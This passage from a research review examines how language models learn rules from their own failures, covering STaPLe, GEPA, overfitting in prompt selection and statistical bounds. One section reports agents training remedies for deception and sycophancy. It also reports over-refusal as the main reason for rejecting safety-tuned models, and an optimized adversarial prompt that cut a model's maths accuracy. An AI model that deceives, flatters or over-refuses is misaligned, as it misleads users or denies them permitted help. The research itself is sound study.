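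The lists support this. Llama's and Granite's most common principles both concern clarity and brevity, and 22 of Qwen's 49 entries contain "clarity" or "clarify". A few of the remaining principles are as narrow as any in the classification systems, such as Granite's advice to consider a pet's natural habitat.

In one example, Llama had to write a blog post about Japan in fewer than 300 words. Its first draft was too long. It then wrote the rule "Conciseness and Clarity" and produced a second draft that met the limit. But the second draft placed the Kinkaku-ji temple in Tokyo, while the first had correctly placed it in Kyoto.

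### Letting a model choose the remedy

STaPLe relies on principles to correct weak answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead let agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 choose the remedy. The agents had to reduce a failure such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and could use any training method that fitted into about 30 minutes on one GPU. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see any test questions.

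For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the mean is zero, so a method can't score well by improving results on only one kind of test.

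The methods make little use of written principles. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference training, mostly on the target model's own answers. Instructions are used only temporarily. In one proposal to reduce sycophancy, the target model continues a conversation twice, once when told to hold its position and once when told to give in. Preference training then favours the first continuation, and the instructions are removed, as in context distillation.

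Before training, each agent did have to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises and why its method should help. The system then froze the text so that nobody could adjust the explanation to fit the result. The paper for the best method against deception attributed the failure to false statements in the prompt overriding facts the model had learned. The method used pairs of training examples that differed only in whether the statement in the prompt was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same idea to separate manipulation from ordinary political questions.

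An experiment on sycophancy shows how much the training method can matter. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with different restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on public, templated or self-generated data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus KL training against a copy of the target model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

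Training the model to match a prompted copy's probabilities worked far better than training it to imitate chosen text. The winning unrestricted method also used distillation, but it made its teacher by altering the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Each condition had only one run, on a model with 2 billion weights, and the scores come from the benchmarks the agents were optimizing.

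### Side effects

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. But with 200 to 300 questions per test, their check could miss a drop of 11 points or more. Scores on the ordinary version of IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer who trained rules into a model this way might find that it had become worse at following new rules in its prompt.

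Two longer searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, addressed ten safety problems at once and checked for over-refusal. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 on the combined safety measure but failed the over-refusal check. The best submission that passed got 21.6. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one. Without that check, the search would have selected models that refused too much. A rule-writing loop given only harmful answers has a similar problem.

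In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, but Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can create false confidence because it can contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks already measure partly to avoid this problem, but their loose check on instruction-following suggests that benchmarks don't remove it entirely.

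### Prompt and weights compared

The usual argument for training rules into a model is the cost of processing them with every query. If the rules have $m$ tokens at a price of $c$ each, and training and testing a new version costs $T$, training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{T}{m\,c}$$

queries. With invented figures of 2,000 tokens, $1 per million tokens and $500 for training, that is 250,000 queries. If caching makes the rules 83% cheaper, as it did for ACE's input, the number rises to about 1.5 million. Every later change to the rules starts the count again. None of these studies measures the full cost both ways, and STaPLe may even make queries more expensive, because its trained models write a draft and a principle before the answer that counts.

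Correcting a bad rule should be easier in a prompt, though this too is inferred rather than measured. One rule in Llama's constitution is to "provide a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when the model lacks direct information. That is close to one of the failures Chen and colleagues tried to remove, answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. Someone could delete the rule from a prompt, but in a STaPLe model it has already shaped the weights, which is why Ramji and colleagues recommend that people review the principles after each round of discovery, before training. Retraining a small model takes only half an hour in Chen and colleagues' setup, so checking what else changed is the slower part.

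Unlike RIMRULE's written rules, trained weights can't be transferred between models, but a training method can be reused. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on larger models for all ten failures, though each new model had to be trained separately.

Reading the rules in a prompt doesn't show whether the model follows them. STaPLe allows a partial check because the model names its principle in the answer. After the fourth round, a judge found that the rewrite reflected the named principle better than the first draft did in 73% to 82% of cases. In the rest, the label was unhelpful or misleading as a guide to what had changed. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) offers a compromise, compressing the whole prompt into one learned token without changing the model's weights. The token takes up less space than the prompt and is easy to remove,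 but a person can't read it or edit a single rule inside it.

The case for training is clearest when the rule text may be missing, because a model that relies on its prompt loses any rules left out of it. But training doesn't automatically prevent dependence on the prompt. *P^2O* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that adds helpful instructions to hard problems, notes that a model can go on depending on those instructions if it also trains with them present. The method therefore generates answers with the instructions but updates the model as if it had seen only the original problem. A test of whether a model has internalized rules has to remove their text, as SGASA's did.

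Training can also outperform a list of rules given enough labelled examples, as fine-tuning did against ConstitutionalExperts on the ParlAI messages. But the fine-tuned model learned from the labels and had no written rules to preserve. Developers can also combine training with a list of rules, as RIMRULE's experiments did.

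## Do the rules work beyond the failures they came from?

Tests of induced rules differ widely in how close their cases are to the failures that produced the rules. The closest test reruns the failed case with the new rule in place, as RIMRULE does before accepting a rule. Most systems test rules on new cases of the same kind, such as other TREC questions about companies.

Changing the tools or topics makes the test harder. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) groups its tasks by source article, so that the 500 test tasks share no topic with the 48 tasks used to write and select prompts. Researchers can also test the rules on another dataset, family of attacks or model. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues moved prompts unchanged from one model to another in *GEPA* (2025). Zhu, Xue and colleagues did the same with a rule library from their method, Hypotheses-to-Theories,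 in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023). The most demanding test uses an adversary who watches the model's replies and adapts the attack.

| System | Failure signal | Furthest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Known answers to a few examples | New questions from the same benchmark | Gains on some models, losses on others |
| MAC | Labelled private phrases | New documents of the same type | Ahead of rivals on legal and finance documents |
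| ACE | Correct answers, or whether code ran | New tasks in the same benchmark | Large gains, but losses on one dataset without answers |
| *RIMRULE* | Failed runs paired with correct ones | New tools; other models | Small gains in nearly every test |
| GEPA | Scores with written feedback | Another model | About three quarters of the usual gain |
| Hypotheses-to-Theories | Known answers | Longer problems; problems retold as stories; another model | Mostly large gains, but few for the weaker model in arithmetic |
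| IterAlign | Another model's judgement | A separate safety benchmark | Often more harmless, but with no control for the rules |
| SGASA | The model's own judgement of a few seeds | New attack collections; adaptive attackers | Strong on fixed attacks, much weaker on adaptive ones |

Only SGASA includes tests against an attacker who adapts, and those tests targeted models with the guideline trained into their weights. It is still unknown how well a rule written in the prompt would hold up against such an attacker.

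### How selection creates gains

Even a test on new cases can mislead if the system also uses those cases to choose its rules. That is how the best of 20 useless rules could score 87% on cases that the model gets right 80% of the time. If 30 lists of rules all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the system scores each one on 100 cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in a score, is

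$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

If the 30 scores were independent, the best list would on average score about two standard errors above the mean, or about 0.88. It would appear to gain eight points even though its rules are no better than the rest.

In practice, all the lists are tested on the same 100 cases. Most lists get the easy cases right and the hard ones wrong, so their scores are correlated and differ less from one another. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the highest score averages about 0.84. If all 30 lists produce identical answers, picking the best one does not raise the expected score.

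Scoring every new prompt on the same cases doesn't correct for a set that is unusually easy or hard. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that one starting program's scores on sets of 16 cases ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high. A fair comparison therefore requires scoring the starting prompt on the same cases as the new ones.

Choosing the best-scoring candidate can still make a gain look larger than it is. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* estimates the size of this effect from how much individual answers changed in real runs. An optimizer called SkillOpt checked 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems. If all 20 were useless, the best would still typically appear to gain 6.2 points. GEPA checked only three candidates on 100 problems, where chance would produce a gain above 4.9 points about once in 20 tries.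 It actually gained 6.0 points on those problems, and most of that gain held on the test set.

There is also a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the scores are correlated. If someone fixes $M$ candidates before looking at $n$ randomly drawn cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 30 candidates, 100 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.19. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,400 cases, far more than most of these systems use for validation.

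Repeated editing breaks the assumption that the candidates were fixed in advance. If the rule writer bases each edit on how earlier edits scored, the later candidates depend on the cases used for scoring. The bound would then have to cover every candidate the system could have written after any possible set of scores.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method, REUSE, that limits the number of possible candidates by revealing only whether the system accepted each edit. Over 20 yes-or-no decisions, a rule writer with no other source of variation could produce about a million different candidates. On 100 cases, the margin is then 0.30, compared with 0.18 for 20 fixed candidates. If the rule writer can read the validation failures themselves, this calculation no longer applies.

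These are worst cases, and researchers who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores compression as an explanation, since a method that fits in a short prompt has little room for the quirks of particular cases. In the same experiments, though, agents told to maximize validation performance at all costs did sometimes overfit, with validation results more than 10% better than their held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

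RIMRULE's preference for short libraries relies on a similar idea, but a short rule can also fit a few cases by accident. BayesPO's length constraint, for example, was a short rule tuned to six examples.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses one set of cases to rewrite prompts and another to select among them. In each round, it runs a prompt on three training cases and collects the model's reasoning, its tool calls and written feedback, such as which documents a search missed. A reflecting model uses these to diagnose the problem and rewrite one part of the system's instructions. If the new prompt does better on the same three cases, GEPA scores it on the full validation set.

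GEPA instructs its reflecting model to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find. NLPG does the opposite and bans copying names and dates. GEPA's instruction probably explains why folders called Rome and Santorini appear in its AppWorld prompt.

GEPA keeps every prompt that is best, or tied for best, on at least one validation case, unless another prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. It then randomly picks one of these prompts to edit, with probability proportional to the number of cases on which that prompt is best or tied. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten cases, and prompt B solves five, including the two that A misses. Editing only the highest-scoring prompt would discard whatever B does right on those two. GEPA would instead pick A with probability 8/13 and B with probability 5/13.

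Agrawal and colleagues compared selection methods on four tasks. GEPA's method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always editing the highest-scoring prompt raised it to 54.9.

The main experiments covered six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching for several documents, and PUPA requires rewriting private requests so that an outside model can help without receiving personal details. AIME and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests, and IFBench checks whether answers follow constraints such as using a word three times. The table gives test scores, and the last column is for GPT-4.1 Mini using prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B.

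| Task | Qwen3-8B, start | Qwen3-8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
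| Average | 45.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

The PUPA results show no sign of overfitting. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the validation score rose from 82.3 for the starting prompt to 94.7 for one of GEPA's later prompts, and the test score rose from 78.6 to 94.5. Across the tasks, Agrawal and colleagues report a smaller gap between validation and test scores for GEPA than for methods that put examples in the prompt. They suggest this is because newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own outputs.

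When GPT-4.1 Mini used Qwen's prompts, about half of the total gain came from HotpotQA. The starting prompt for that task only told the model to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini explained that this was the second search and should look for documents the first had missed. That explanation applies to every question and any model, but the system's developers could have written it without seeing a failure.

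IFBench is a harder test because its 58 kinds of constraint don't appear in the training or validation data. GEPA's gains there were small, and a version that merges prompts from separate lines of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2. GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation score, and the starting prompt is one of the candidates. So the merged version's prompt must have scored at least as well as the starting prompt on validation, even though it did worse on the new constraints.

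A prompt's effect can also carry over to new cases without the prompt containing any insight. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to find an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail on older AIME problems. The resulting prompt mixed the formatting instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On AIME 2025, it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

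### Overfitting in practice

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of validation and test gains. GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, for up to three rounds. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 points on test cases, so the test gain was about two thirds of the validation gain. Twelve of the prompts improved accuracy on validation cases, but three of those lowered it on test cases.

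One of the three was for a task about hearsay, the legal rule that limits second-hand evidence. GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on 25 validation cases but lost two points on 49 test cases. The new prompt corrected eight test answers and made nine others wrong, so about a third of the outcomes changed even though the overall score barely moved.

Mitra and Mahmud also tried telling GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. In an exploratory test, this reduced the number of changed answers by about 40% but didn't improve test accuracy. In another experiment, they deliberately gave it the test cases as feedback, and accuracy on those cases was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the cases were withheld.

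More validation cases can help even if the rule writer proposes the same rules. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tests this with MIPROv2, a version of the optimizer that MAC's designers used for comparison. On TREC, MIPROv2 proposed the same instructions with small and large validation sets. The large set raised the gain on held-out questions from 5.8 to 11.4 points because it let MIPROv2 pick better instructions from those proposals. It also reduced the overstatement of the gain from 5.5 points to 0.7. With only 16 cases, six to nine candidates sometimes tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the earliest one.

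Using the same cases to write rules and to select them makes the problem worse. In a stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered HotpotQA questions while the system repeatedly changed its memory and its choice of evidence. The system used the same 20 questions to write and select these changes. Average validation gains reached 24.4 points, but the gains on 100 test questions diverged from them. The changes weren't written rules, but a rule-writing loop that reuses its cases runs the same risk.

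Researchers disagree about how much GEPA memorizes. *p1* (2026) reports that on varied reasoning problems, GEPA's prompts scored close to the original model and seemed to memorize training material. *P^2O* argues that its own use of GEPA did not lead to memorization. Fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard problems usually reached the reflecting model, and GEPA kept a change only if it also helped on 300 other problems. An instruction that just stored a training answer would fail that check, but it can't rule out lucky gains on those 300 problems or advice that suits only that kind of problem.

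### Good rules, badly applied

A correct rule can also fail because the model doesn't apply it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) separated writing a rule from using it. GPT-4 saw a few examples, proposed up to five rules, and revised the best one after seeing which examples that rule failed on. A program then applied the final rule to new examples, so a failure couldn't come from the model misapplying it.

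One of the tasks, MiniSCAN, has 14 examples of made-up words translated into sequences of colours. When GPT-4 answered directly, it did not get all the new examples right in any set. When GPT-4 wrote rules and a program applied them, all the new examples were right in 85% of sets. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, this fell to almost zero.

Qiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions to a bad rule instead of starting again. Given a puzzle about lists of numbers, it first proposed removing the value 2. After seeing errors, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained it, and otherwise remove 2. The new rule fit one more example but was no closer to the real pattern. Similarly, ConstitutionalExperts sometimes added a rule for a single comment.

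Later tests have had mixed results. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learn and apply logical rules about as accurately as people do, but cautions that accurate answers don't prove that a model is using the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes research in which models often classified new examples correctly without being able to state the general rule.

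In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models and people had to discover the rules of text games. Players who stated the rules more accurately tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker for models (0.54) than for people (0.85).

Models still have trouble applying even simple rules to long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a list are positive: assume that they are, read from left to right, and change the answer if one is not. The procedure helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists got longer.

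More reasoning doesn't always help models find the rule either. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on games with ordinary rules and hidden exceptions. On one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. TREC's hidden convention about companies is a simpler case of the same problem.

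### Filtering by coverage and confidence

Hypotheses-to-Theories avoids asking the model to judge its own rules. The model solves training problems step by step and states each rule it uses, such as $5 + A = F$ in base 16, where $A$ stands for ten and $F$ for fifteen. For each rule $r$, a program counts its appearances $n_r$ and how many of those solutions reached the right answer, $c_r$. The rule enters the library if

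$$n_r \ge k \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_r}{n_r} \ge p$$

A rule's coverage is the number of times it is used, and its confidence is the fraction of those times that the answer is correct. The method uses coverage to filter out rules too specific to come up again, and confidence to filter out rules that usually lead to wrong answers. Unlike LEAP, it learns from successes as well as failures.

The filter scores a rule by whether the whole solution is correct, so a correct rule gets low confidence if it often appears alongside a false one. A rule can also score well by luck, because Zhu and colleagues never required more than three appearances. If a model solves 60% of its problems, a rule that makes no difference and appears three times has about a 22% chance of appearing only in correct solutions.

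The gains were still large. With worked examples in the prompt, adding the rule library raised GPT-4's accuracy from 50.6% to 64.3% on family relationships, and from 57.4% to 78.4% on addition in unfamiliar number bases. When Zhu and colleagues kept the rules but replaced their conclusions with random ones, accuracy fell to 9.9% and 23.7%, respectively. The content of the rules clearly matters, but false rules are a harsher control than generic advice would be.

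The test problems were often longer than the training problems. GPT-4 learned its addition rules from two-digit numbers, and on four-digit numbers its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 84.6% in base 16 but stayed at 46.2% in base 11. It learned its family rules from chains of two or three relationships, and on chains of ten its accuracy rose from 20% to 36%, though judging by the scores, that test probably had only about 25 questions. The same rules raised its accuracy by 10.4 points when the family relationships appeared in a story.

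Giving GPT-4's rules to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy on family-relationship problems from 21.2% to 48.4%. On arithmetic, it scored 23.7% with GPT-4's rules, slightly less than with its own. Zhu and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 tended to keep using ordinary decimal arithmetic even with the correct rules in its prompt.

### Three ways a rule can fail

When accuracy doesn't improve, the rule may be too narrow or too broad, or it may be sound but the model doesn't follow it. The $40 shirt with a 25% discount and 10% tax can illustrate all three problems.

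| Failure | Example | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "If a $40 shirt is 25% off, charge tax on $30" | The original case is fixed, but similar cases still fail because the rule doesn't cover them |
| Too broad | "Always apply a percentage to the latest total" | Answers that were right, such as those on simple interest, become wrong with the rule and right again without it |
| Sound but not followed | "Charge sales tax on the discounted price" | Applying the rule exactly gives the right answer, but the model still charges tax on $40 |

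An overall score can't distinguish these failures. Researchers need to compare individual answers with and without the rule, and repeat the runs to see how many answers change by chance.

To detect that a model isn't following a rule, researchers also need someone or something that can apply the rule correctly. Qiu and colleagues used a program, but no program can apply a rule such as "respect people's autonomy". A stronger model could apply it instead, as long as researchers also test that model without the rule, since the model might have given the right answers anyway.

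Most rule-writing loops don't make these distinctions. If the model ignores a sound rule, the loop treats this as another failure and may add an exception or a second rule. The list gets longer, but the problem is that the model doesn't apply the rules it already has.

### Which models the evidence covers

Much of this evidence comes from models that are no longer current. The 2023 experiments on finding and applying rules mainly used GPT-4, and GEPA's main results come from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. In Mitra and Mahmud's study, the much stronger GPT-5 wrote the prompts for small models from 2024 and 2025.

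Newer models may gain less from prompts written for other models. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to develop prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 100% on algebra and 94.4% on difficult science questions with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten prompt than with these prompts on both tests, and so did GLM 5 on algebra. Judging by the scores, each test may have had only 36 questions, so some of these differences could be chance.

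None of these studies tests whether a 2026 frontier model can write rules from its own failures that work on new cases. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has models improve a system's data, training and surrounding software, so it can't isolate the effect of written rules. Good validation results in that benchmark did not reliably predict test results. GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, but it scored 13.5% on the test, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3.
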